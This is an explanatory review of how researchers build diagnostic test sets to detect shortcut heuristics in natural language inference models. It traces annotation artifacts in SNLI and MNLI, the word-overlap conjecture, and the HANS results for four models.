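# Hypothesis-driven diagnostic test sets for heuristics learned by neural models

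## What is a diagnostic test set, and what does it mean for a model to have learned a heuristic?

A diagnostic test set is a collection of examples on which a model that relies on one particular shortcut will give wrong answers, in a pattern that researchers can state beforehand. A neural network learns its rules through a training procedure that adjusts millions of numbers until the outputs match the answers in a training set. The network can therefore learn any rule that fits the training examples, including one that people didn't intend. A heuristic, or shortcut, is a rule that gives the right answer on most training examples but is not valid for the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that recognize cows well but fail when the cow is on a beach, because they rely on the grass.

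### Natural language inference

Much of the work on such tests concerns one language task, natural language inference (NLI). A model takes two sentences, a premise and a "hypothesis", and assigns one of three labels. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so the label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so the label is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, since the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

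The word "hypothesis" can confuse newcomers because it can mean either the second sentence of an NLI pair or a guess that an experiment checks. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) uses it both ways. Here, "hypothesis sentence" means the second sentence of an NLI pair, and "conjecture" means a researcher's guess that a model uses a particular shortcut.

The dog sentences come from the instructions for writing the SNLI dataset, which *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, read photo captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, they wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs, split almost evenly among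 the three labels. About a tenth of the pairs each got labels from four more people, and in 98% of those pairs at least three of the five labels agreed.

Photo captions cover a narrow range of English, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides and government reports. Their dataset, MNLI, has about 433,000 pairs, of which 392,702 are for training. The 387 annotators got essentially the same request for three sentences per premise. In both datasets, paid annotators wrote each of these sentences to fit a label they had been given.

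### Why held-out accuracy cannot settle the matter

Researchers usually evaluate a trained model by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on unseen examples from the same source as the training data. This reveals when a model has only memorized its training examples, but not when it has picked up the habits of the people who wrote them, because the held-out examples reflect the same habits.

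Those habits are strong. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% of SNLI right, against 34% for always choosing the most common label, even though the label describes how the hypothesis relates to the missing premise. Words such as "nobody" and "never" marked many of the contradictions. On MNLI the classifier scored 53.9% for genres that appear in the training data and 52.3% for genres that do not, so most of these clues remain when the genre changes.

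Geirhos and colleagues show the logical problem more clearly with a toy experiment, in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. All three also work on held-out pictures with the same layout, so accuracy on those pictures doesn't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had learned to go by position.

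*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on every input in the training domain but has a shorter description. No observation from that domain can therefore distinguish the two. In real datasets, the shortcut usually fails on a few training examples, but these may barely affect the score. McCoy and colleagues counted 261 pairs in MNLI's training set that contradict the word-overlap shortcut described below. A model could get all of them wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy.

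Models with nearly the same held-out score can behave very differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took BERT, a language model Google had already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tuned it 100 times on MNLI. Fine-tuning means further training on data for a particular task. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. Held-out accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on sentence pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%.

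### Support cases and conflict cases

An example *x* has a correct answer *y*(*x*), and the heuristic gives the answer *h*(*x*). The example is a support case if *h*(*x*) = *y*(*x*) and a conflict case if *h*(*x*) ≠ *y*(*x*). Support cases far outnumber conflict cases among the training examples to which a heuristic applies, which is why a network might learn it. A diagnostic test set contains many conflict cases, along with support cases for comparison.

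The lexical-overlap heuristic makes a good worked example. Its rule is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis sentence also occurs in the premise. Take this pair:

- Premise: "The actor was paid by the judge."
- Hypothesis sentence: "The actor paid the judge."

"The", "actor", "paid" and "judge" all occur in the premise, so *h*(*x*) is entailment. But the money went from the judge to the actor, so *y*(*x*) is not entailment, and the pair is a conflict case. If we change the premise to "The judge was paid by the actor" and keep the same hypothesis sentence, the heuristic still predicts entailment, this time correctly. The two premises contain the same seven words, so a model that ignores word order must give both pairs the same answer and gets exactly one right.

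Whether the conflict case is neutral or a contradiction is debatable, since the actor might have paid the judge as well. McCoy and colleagues avoided the dispute by merging the two labels into "non-entailment". With two possible answers and equal numbers of support and conflict cases, the expected scores are these:

| What the model does | Support cases | Conflict cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
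| Follows a valid rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follows the heuristic | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses between the two answers | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last column shows why the two groups are reported separately. *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018) tested InferSent, a system that turns sentences into lists of numbers, on comparisons such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man", paired with the same words in the same or the reverse order. The breakdown showed that InferSent had labeled most of the pairs entailment, whereas its overall score of 50.37% looked like random guessing.

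Scores well below chance therefore suggest that a model is using a heuristic, since a confused model would not be wrong so consistently. On HANS, the test set that McCoy and colleagues built from sentence pairs like the one about the actor and the judge, four NLI models mostly scored under 10% on the conflict cases. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) also treated below-chance accuracy as informative. It taught people and small networks categories that followed a rule with exceptions, and took below-chance accuracy on the exceptions as a sign that a learner was applying the rule to everything.

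A model that answers "entailment" to every question would also score 100% on the entailment items and 0% on the others, because "entailment" is the heuristic's answer on every item of such a test. Held-out accuracy can rule this out, because such a model would get only about a third of MNLI right.

The design carries over to tasks with more than two outcomes. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies it to robots that act on verbal instructions and camera images. In training, task A always appears with visual cue A, and task B with cue B. The test swaps the cues. The "shortcut rate" is the share of test episodes in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the one in the instruction. A robot can also fail at both tasks, so the shortcut rate directly separates shortcut-following from incompetence.

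### What "learned" means

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), a work of philosophy, distinguishes conforming to a rule, which only requires that inputs and outputs match it, from knowing the rule in a stronger sense. A network that sorts cats from dogs may conform to both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat". A conflict case, such as a floppy-eared cat, would separate the two, but it only narrows down which rules the behavior fits. When researchers write that a model "has learned" a heuristic, the direct evidence is usually behavioral, namely that the model's answers match the heuristic's prediction *h* where it differs from the correct label *y*.

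Even for much stronger models, a correct answer is weak evidence about the rule behind it. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave colored-grid puzzles to three reasoning models and asked each for its answer and its rule. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the color in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed taking the least frequent colors, sorting them by their numerical codes and returning the second smallest. This rule fit the demonstrations and happened to produce the right output. A model may not have used the rule it states, though in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, the output did follow from the stated rule.

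A shortcut in the data is also different from a shortcut in the model. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) analyzes a simple mathematical case in which a misleading correlation in the training data does not guarantee that the learner will use it, and using it does not guarantee failure at test time. A learner that has adopted the shortcut does worse than chance only if the correlation changes sign in the test data. A set of conflict cases is designed to reverse the correlation in this way.

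### How this differs from other tests

Evaluation on specially built examples is older than neural NLP. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, trace these "challenge sets" back to the test suites of the 1990s and contrast them with ordinary benchmarks, which mostly measure average performance on naturally occurring text. A set called "diagnostic" need not test for a shortcut. *GLUE* (2018), a benchmark that ranks systems by their average score over several tasks, includes a hand-picked "diagnostic dataset" whose examples are tagged by linguistic phenomenon. A low score under a tag suggests something the model handles poorly, but the tag doesn't come with a prior prediction of which wrong answer the model will give, or why.

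Testing a model on a benchmark from a different source also doesn't reliably show whether it relies on shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked question-answering models by their accuracy on outside datasets and again by their reliance on five known shortcuts. They measured reliance by splitting ordinary held-out questions into those that a shortcut solves and those that it does not, then taking the relative drop in accuracy between the groups. Choosing the "most robust" model by its accuracy on some of the outside datasets could mean choosing one with a 23% larger average dependence on shortcuts, partly because the outside datasets contain the same shortcuts.

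An adversarial search, by contrast, collects errors of any kind. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), crowd workers received a passage and a target label and kept writing hypothesis sentences until the model got one wrong or they ran out of tries. Other people then checked the labels. The model attacked in the first round scores 0% on that round's test set by construction, so the score isn't evidence that the model learned any particular rule. The method can find weaknesses that nobody had thought of, which a test for a specific shortcut is poorly suited to do.

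In probing, researchers train a second classifier to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal activations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. Belinkov and Glass cite a translation system whose activations let a probe recover tense about 90% of the time, while the translations had the right tense only 79% of the time. A diagnostic test set measures what the model does without access to its internals, so it works equally well on a program of hand-written rules.

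### Where a conjecture can come from

Somebody has to think of *h* before anyone can build the test. There are four places to get it:

- The training environment, meaning the training data, the procedure that produced them and the objective the model was trained on. Gururangan and colleagues conjectured that the framing of the writing task shaped what SNLI's workers wrote. "Animal" and "outdoors", both from the example in the instructions, turned out to be among the words most typical of entailment.
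- Errors already observed. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, analyzed a system's mistakes and built tests around the phenomena behind most of them, word overlap and negation included.
- The learner's architecture. A model that discards word order cannot tell who paid whom, whatever its training data contain.
- Theory of the task. Dasgupta and colleagues started from the principle that meaning depends on how words combine, and wrote pairs in which reordering the words changes the label.

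A paper can contain training-data statistics even if its conjecture came from failures. After seeing InferSent's errors, for example, Dasgupta and colleagues went back to SNLI to check the "ecological validity" of the shortcuts they suspected, meaning how reliably each cue predicts the correct answer in the training data. A conjecture is environment-first if researchers drew it from the training environment before they saw any relevant error, and failure-first if they drew it from errors they had already observed.

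If researchers can regularly identify a shortcut from the training environment alone, then knowing how a model was trained gives them some ability to predict its failures. Otherwise, that knowledge may only explain failures they have already seen.

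## Where did the suspicion about word overlap come from?

Four works from 2018 led, by different routes, to the conjecture that NLI models use word overlap as a shortcut. Dasgupta and colleagues released theirs in February, and Gururangan and colleagues released theirs in March. The March paper describes the February one as parallel work, so the two groups probably didn't take the idea from each other. The other two works followed later in the year. Lai and Hockenmaier had already reported the pattern in the data in 2014, when they found that overlap and negation strongly predicted the labels in SICK, a smaller NLI dataset. Suspecting that a trained model relies on such a pattern goes further, and it matters whether the people who suspected this had already seen a model fail.

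### Cues left by the writing task

Gururangan and colleagues started from the annotators' task. Writing a sentence that must be false differs from writing one that must be true, and if people develop a routine for each, the sentence alone will reveal its label. The paper doesn't explain how they came to suspect this, but two of its six authors, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith, had found the same thing in another dataset a year earlier.

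That dataset was the story cloze task, in which a program reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. For each story, one person had written both the right ending and the wrong one. The dataset's creators had tried nine simple methods on it, and all scored close to chance. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple classifier on stylistic features of the endings: their length and short runs of words and letters. It picked the right ending 72.4% of the time without reading the first four sentences, 2.3 points below the best system at the time. Wrong endings were slightly shorter and used more negative words, such as "hates".

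Schwartz and colleagues blamed the instructions, and they ran a small check on COPA, another commonsense dataset, whose writers were told to be brief and to avoid proper names and slang. The same classifier got 53.2% there, barely better than guessing, but COPA is much smaller, which could also explain the low score.

SNLI's workers had an even more explicit version of this task, with three kinds of sentence to write, so the conjecture carried over easily. Their premise-blind classifier, which got 67% of SNLI right from the hypothesis sentences alone, bore it out. Two other types of classifier gave similar results. To find the cues, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

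PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The value is above zero when a word and a label occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated. Adding 100 to the raw counts kept very rare words from topping the list. "Sleeping" was associated with contradictions, probably because it rules out nearly any activity in a caption, and so was "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Neutral sentences often contained "because" or an adjective like "tall" or "sad", as if the writer had added a detail that the caption neither confirmed nor ruled out.

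Cues in the data don't prove that full NLI models use them, so the group split the test sets into pairs that the premise-blind classifier got right and pairs that it got wrong. The best of three NLI models scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole and 72.7% on the pairs that the classifier had missed. The drop suggests that the model uses the cues, but those pairs may also be harder for other reasons. Unlike a diagnostic test set, the split also doesn't predict any particular wrong answer.

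Other people had the same idea at about the same time. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, name the story cloze results as their inspiration. They tested a model that sees only the hypothesis on ten NLI datasets. It beat the most-common-label baseline on six of them and scored 69.0% on SNLI. They also mention similar work by Tsuchiya and a student's course project that had independently found the problem in SNLI. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses a hypothesis-only model as its baseline for such cues.

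The writing task made it fairly easy to guess that cues would exist, but it was harder to guess which datasets would have them. Poliak and colleagues expected a model that couldn't see the premises to do best on the DPR dataset, because its hypotheses repeat almost everything in the premise. For the premise "People raise dogs because they are obedient", the hypothesis is "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". The model scored 49.95% on DPR, no better than always giving the same label. On SPR, where the hypotheses came from a program filling in templates rather than from human writers, it scored 86.6% and beat the best published system, which also used the premises.

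### Same words in a different order

Dasgupta and colleagues weren't looking for shortcuts. They wanted to know whether InferSent, then a leading sentence encoder, captured how words combine. Their Comparisons set has 14,670 pairs of each of three types, all with a premise of the form "X is more Y than Z":

| Type | Entailed hypothesis sentence | Contradicted hypothesis sentence | Accuracy of a model without word order | Accuracy of InferSent |
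|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | X is more Y than Z | Z is more Y than X | 50.0% | 50.4% |
| More-less | Z is less Y than X | X is less Y than Z | 30.2% | 50.4% |
| Not | Z is not more Y than X | X is not more Y than Z | 49.0% | 45.2% |

InferSent got 84.8% of SNLI's test set right, so these scores were very poor. Its errors also varied with the type of pair. It called nearly all the same-word pairs entailment, and nearly all the more-less pairs and most of the "not" pairs contradiction. The researchers proposed three heuristics based on this pattern: high word overlap suggests entailment, a pair of opposites suggests contradiction, and a negation in only one of the sentences also suggests contradiction.

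They checked how ecologically valid these rules were in SNLI only afterwards. Ecological validity is a term from psychology. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2019), a longer version of the study, connects it to the theory of ecological rationality, which holds that people's rules of thumb can work almost perfectly in the environment where they learned them.

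The negation rule passed this check. In SNLI, 58.4% of the pairs with a negation such as "no" or "not" were contradictions. Among the 10,000 pairs with the highest word overlap, which look most like the test items, the figure was 60.0%. But only 3.3% of SNLI's contradictions contain a negation.

The rule about opposites did less well. Across SNLI, 61.2% of pairs with opposites were contradictions, but among those with high overlap, only 28.9% were contradictions and 34.3% were entailments. Dasgupta and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of contradictions among high-overlap pairs. They may well be right, but if so, training on those pairs gave a model little basis for predicting "contradiction" when two otherwise identical sentences contained opposites.

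### What high overlap predicts

To check the overlap rule, the researchers ranked SNLI's pairs by the number of shared words divided by the total number of words, and counted the labels at the top of the ranking:

| SNLI pairs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.4% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 with the highest overlap | 39.5% | 35.7% | 24.8% |
| 1,000 with the highest overlap | 50.8% | 40.7% | 8.5% |

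The 2018 paper took this as support for the idea that InferSent had learned to predict entailment from overlap. But the strongest effect in the table is on contradiction, whose share falls to about a quarter of its level in SNLI as a whole, while the share of entailment rises by only half. Answering "entailment" for all of the top 1,000 pairs would be wrong almost half the time, though only 8.5% of those pairs are contradictions.

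In the longer version, Dasgupta and colleagues print the same table but reword the heuristic to say that high overlap biases InferSent against answering "contradiction". This version fits the training data better than the earlier one, but it doesn't explain InferSent's errors as well. A rule against contradiction doesn't favor entailment over neutral, and the two labels are about equally common in the table, yet InferSent chose entailment for nearly every same-word pair.

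A number in the paper by Gururangan and colleagues fits those errors much better. They noticed that entailed sentences in SNLI tend to be short, and guessed that workers often made them by deleting words from the premise. Ignoring word order, they found that the premise contained every word of the hypothesis sentence in 8.8% of entailments but only 0.2% of the other pairs. Since the three labels are equally common, a hypothesis sentence made up entirely of premise words is an entailment about 96% of the time:

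8.8 / (8.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) ≈ 0.96

The two analyses must measure overlap differently. SNLI has about 180,000 entailments, and 8.8% of those is roughly 16,000 pairs. If the ranking had used the share of hypothesis words found in the premise, these pairs would have filled the top 10,000, and far more than 39.5% would have been entailments. The "total" in the overlap rate presumably includes the premise's words, which would rank short sentences cut from long captions low and near-copies with a word or two changed high.

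InferSent's same-word pairs all meet the stricter condition that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. SNLI therefore did support InferSent's answer of "entailment", but the statistic that shows this is different from the one Dasgupta and colleagues computed to explain the errors.

Later models also seem to respond to the stricter condition. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, merged neutral and contradiction into one label, and grouped SNLI's pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise:

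| Hypothesis words found in the premise | BERT's accuracy on entailments | BERT's accuracy on non-entailments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 40% to just under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| Above 0% but under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |

BERT's strong preference for entailment almost disappears once the hypothesis contains a few words that are not in the premise. When overlap is low, BERT has the opposite bias and misses many entailments.

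Dasgupta and colleagues also had more direct evidence that the problem came from the training data. They retrained InferSent from scratch on SNLI plus 40,000 comparisons. It kept its accuracy on SNLI (85.0%) and got nearly all of the held-out comparisons right. So the architecture could learn the correct rule, but SNLI alone didn't provide enough training signal for it to do so. This doesn't establish which statistic in SNLI led the model to learn the wrong rule.

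The longer version reports that the added data also caused a problem. Dasgupta and colleagues showed InferSent some noun phrases only in more-less comparisons, then tested it on those phrases in same-word comparisons. Its accuracy was 67.7%, compared with 95.8% for phrases it had never seen. The model had apparently associated the familiar phrases with the type of comparison in which they had appeared.

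### Stress tests built from a model's mistakes

*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* based its tests most directly on observed failures. Naik and colleagues read 100 errors by the best sentence-encoder model for MNLI and sorted them by apparent cause. Word overlap accounted for 29%, negation for 13% and missing world knowledge for 12%. The rest fell into several smaller categories, except for 26% that had no apparent cause.

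These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers didn't count how often the model got high-overlap pairs right, so an error on such a pair may have had nothing to do with overlap. The category also combines two opposite mistakes: answering "entailment" when the sentences share many words, and answering "neutral" when they share few.

They then turned six of the categories into automatic tests and ran four leading models on them. Guessing would give 33%.

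| Test | How a program made the pairs | Accuracy of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI | No change | 70–74% |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis sentence | 47–58% |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis sentence | 40–52% |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added to the premise five times | 48–64% |
| Antonymy | One word replaced by its opposite | 12–36% |
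| Numerical reasoning | A number altered, or "more than" or "less than" put before it | 21–30% |
| Spelling | One word of the hypothesis sentence misspelled | 51–68% |

The word-overlap test adds a statement that is always true to the hypothesis. This can't change the label, but it adds words that the premise lacks. Despite its name, it doesn't target the lexical-overlap heuristic described earlier. Take the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". All five words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. If we add "and true is true", only five of nine do. The pair is still an entailment, but a model that relies on overlap no longer has the overlap that would lead it to predict one.

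The test therefore checks whether low word overlap makes a model miss entailments. The actor-and-judge example from the previous section checks whether high overlap makes a model predict entailments that aren't there, and a model could pass one check but fail the other.

The errors fit this reading. Wrong "neutral" answers made up 35% of InferSent's mistakes on ordinary MNLI and 86% on the word-overlap test. People who labeled a sample of the test pairs agreed with the original labels 91% of the time, so the oddness of the added phrase probably doesn't explain the errors by itself.

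In the negation test, accuracy fell by about 23 points on average, but the types of error don't support a negation heuristic. Such a heuristic predicts more wrong answers of "contradiction", and Naik and colleagues found no increase in those. Wrong answers of "neutral" increased instead, probably because the other words in "and false is not true" lower the overlap, just as "and true is true" does. The drop in accuracy alone would have looked like strong evidence for the heuristic.

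Training on the added phrase didn't help much either. A simple model trained with "and false is not true" scored 69% on the negation test, but 49% when the phrase was changed to "green is not red".

The antonymy test comes closest to testing the lexical-overlap heuristic. It pairs "I love the Cinderella story" with "I hate the Cinderella story". The sentences differ by only one word, and the right answer is "contradiction". When the models answered wrongly, they chose "entailment" 86% of the time on average.

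This seems inconsistent with the Comparisons results, where InferSent answered "contradiction" when "less" replaced "more". On the antonymy test, InferSent was right only 14% of the time. One possible explanation is that the models had learned particular pairs of opposites rather than opposition in general. Naik and colleagues compared the strongest and weakest models on this test. They found that 90% of the opposites both models handled correctly occurred in contradictions in the training data, compared with 57% of those both got wrong.

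### Sentences that annotators would not write

McCoy and Linzen (2018), in *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, considered what annotators would leave out. They targeted the subsequence heuristic, the rule that a sentence entails any unbroken run of its words. The rule usually works, as when "John likes Baltimore a lot" entails "John likes Baltimore". It fails on "Alice believes Mary is lying", which doesn't entail "Alice believes Mary".

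They conjectured that untrained annotators would hardly ever think of the second kind of pair when asked for a false or uncertain sentence. Almost nothing in the training set would then discourage the heuristic, and almost nothing in the held-out examples would reveal it. They based this prediction about a model on how people produced its data, and they also cite the premise-blind results of Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues as grounds for expecting fallible heuristics. The pilot study includes no count of such pairs in MNLI.

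For the test, they chose a construction that psychologists use to study how people misread sentences, and built the examples from material in MNLI. One example pairs "The Knights believed the story was awful" with "The Knights believed the story". They chose the parts so that the words and the relevant verb-noun combinations had already appeared in the models' training data. They generated 200 pairs, showed each to three crowd workers, and kept the 88 for which at least two workers agreed that the example made sense and was not an entailment.

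The five models shared an architecture and all learned NLI from MNLI, but differed in what their sentence encoders had learned beforehand:

| Earlier training of the encoder | MNLI | The 88 pairs | The same pairs without negation words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI itself | 75% | 8% | 1% |
| Tagging words by grammatical role | 67% | 17% | 3% |
| Generating images from captions | 61% | 24% | 3% |
| Language modeling | 72% | 6% | 0% |
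| None (random weights) | 73% | 3% | 1% |

All the pairs are conflict cases, but the MNLI scores show that the model doesn't answer "entailment" every time. The result is very clear for these sentences, but the set is small and covers only one construction with four verbs, so it provides little evidence about subsequences in general.

The last column came from a second suspicion that arose during the study. McCoy and Linzen looked at the few pairs the models had got right and saw that most had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis sentence, such as "They heard the tapes are of no importance" paired with "They heard the tapes". The "no" has no bearing on whether anyone heard the tapes. If the models were answering "not entailment" because of the negation, deleting it should make them fail, and it did. Even the 24% accuracy fell to 3%. The sample is small, since 24% of 88 pairs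 is only 21, but a deletion is better evidence than a correlation because it changes the suspected cue and little else.

This negation heuristic differs from the one that came from the writing task. Gururangan and colleagues found that a negation in the hypothesis alone points to contradiction, while McCoy and Linzen found models reacting to a negation that only the premise contained. The training data give some reason for this. McCoy and colleagues later noted that 133 of the 261 MNLI pairs that contradict the lexical-overlap heuristic have a negation in the premise only. A model could therefore handle about half of the counterexamples by keeping the overlap heuristic and adding an exception for negation.

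### Which suspicions came before the failures

Of the four works, only the one by Gururangan and colleagues was environment-first. They reasoned from the annotators' task, though they probably had in mind the story cloze result, which had shown that such a task could leave cues. Dasgupta and colleagues were failure-first about the heuristics. They took their test from a theory of language, but they named the shortcuts after seeing InferSent's errors and looked at SNLI last. Naik and colleagues were failure-first by design, and describe their tests as "grounded in failings of current state-of-the-art models". The pilot study by McCoy and Linzen was mixed. The subsequence conjecture came from thinking about annotators, and the negation conjecture came from the models' answers.

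When McCoy and colleagues introduced the lexical overlap heuristic in the HANS paper, they cited Dasgupta and colleagues and Naik and colleagues for it, whose work had started from model failures. But Gururangan and colleagues had published the best evidence in the data for that heuristic, the 8.8% and 0.2% figures, without having seen any model make the error. They used the figures to explain how annotators write. Their main classifier could not have revealed the problem because it wasn't given the premise, so it couldn't compare the words in the premise and hypothesis.

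## How was the lexical-overlap conjecture tested, and what did HANS find?

Each test described so far covered a narrow range of sentences, such as comparisons, pairs with an added phrase, or one construction with four verbs. To find out whether the problem was general, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs of thirty kinds, and ran four NLI models on it.

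### Three heuristics, one inside another

HANS targets three heuristics. Each one predicts "entailment" whenever the hypothesis sentence is built from the premise in a certain way.

| Heuristic | A premise entails... | Support case | Conflict case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made up of its words | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." → "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctors visited the lawyer." → "The lawyer visited the doctors." |
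| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer." → "Tourists helped the lawyer." | "The senator near the lawyer danced." → "The lawyer danced." |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit inside it | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted." → "The judges shouted." | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." → "The actor slept." |

The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, because a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause, is always an unbroken run of words. The subsequence heuristic is in turn a special case of the lexical-overlap heuristic, because an unbroken run taken from the premise contains only the premise's words. "The lawyer danced" falls under only the subsequence and lexical-overlap heuristics. Its words are adjacent in the premise, but "the lawyer" is the object of "near", and the senator is the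 one who danced.

To keep the results separate, McCoy and colleagues tested each heuristic only on pairs that no narrower heuristic covers.

### Why they expected models to learn these rules

McCoy and colleagues give two reasons. One is a count of the pairs in MNLI's training set that fit each heuristic and the pairs that contradict it:

| Heuristic | Support cases | Conflict cases | How often the heuristic is right |
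|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89.2% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 94.7% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 94.5% |

Because the heuristics are nested, each row includes the pairs in the rows below it. Without the subsequence pairs, lexical overlap has 884 support cases and 189 conflict cases, so it is right 82% of the time. This figure is a fairer comparison for HANS because its lexical-overlap items also exclude subsequences.

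About a third of MNLI's pairs are entailments, but among the 2,419 training pairs where the overlap heuristic applies, 2,158 are. Overlap is therefore a strong cue where it applies, but those pairs make up only 0.6% of the 392,702 in the training set. Guessing among the three labels would get about 806 of them right, so following the heuristic instead raises accuracy on the whole training set by only a third of a percentage point. These counts are a good guide to which mistake a model will make if it relies on overlap, but a much poorer guide to whether it will come to rely on it.

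*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reports 727 non-entailment pairs in MNLI in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise, while the HANS paper reports 261. The counts probably differ because the two groups' programs split or matched words differently.

McCoy and colleagues thought that even the 261 conflict cases might teach a model little, since the negation exception described earlier would account for about half of them. Few of the rest are as clear as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency", which doesn't entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". Because MNLI covers several genres, they attributed the shortage to crowdsourcing and expected any NLI dataset made in the same way to share it.

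Models might also adopt these heuristics because of how they represent a sentence. A model that ignores word order seems likely to adopt the lexical-overlap heuristic. One that reads words in sequence might adopt the subsequence heuristic, and one that works from a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammatical structure, might adopt the constituent heuristic. The HANS paper tested one model of each type, and added BERT because it was then among the best on MNLI.

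### Thirty templates

A program generated the test sentences by filling in templates. One template for the subsequence heuristic pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". Each heuristic has five kinds of support case and five kinds of conflict case, with 1,000 pairs of each kind.

Some constructions, such as the passive, appear in both the support cases and the conflict cases. One support case pairs the premise "The authors were supported by the tourists" with the hypothesis "The tourists supported the authors." The conflict cases pair other passive premises with hypotheses that reverse the roles. A model can't get both kinds right by treating every passive the same way.

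Templates also let McCoy and colleagues rule out two other explanations for a model's answer. The first is plausibility. A model could reject "The book read the student" because books don't read, so the researchers chose nouns that could sensibly be either the subject or the object of the verbs.

The second is unfamiliar grammar. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model that has only seen "believed" followed by a person can't reasonably be expected to know this. They therefore used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each of the relevant patterns. This is a fairly low threshold, but it means that a model can't fail just because the verb never appeared in that pattern during training.

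The price of this control is that the sentences are short, repetitive and sometimes strange ("The lawyer by the actor ran").

### What the four models did

All four models learned the task from MNLI. On the support cases, they scored between 93% and 100% for every heuristic. The conflict cases went very differently:

| Model | How it reads a sentence | MNLI | Conflict: lexical overlap | Conflict: subsequence | Conflict: constituent |
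|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | As words without an order | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | Word by word | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | Phrase by phrase, from a parse tree | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | All words together, with their positions | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50%, so this is the pattern that the heuristics predict. McCoy and colleagues got similar results when they merged the neutral and contradiction labels before training instead of afterwards.

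The prediction based on how each model represents sentences was much less accurate. ESIM, which processes words in order, failed on the conflict cases for every heuristic, not especially those for the subsequence heuristic. SPINN was expected to rely most on the constituent heuristic, but it did better on the conflict cases for that heuristic than DA or ESIM. McCoy and colleagues point out that every model has access to the individual words, so any of them can adopt the broadest heuristic regardless of what else it represents.

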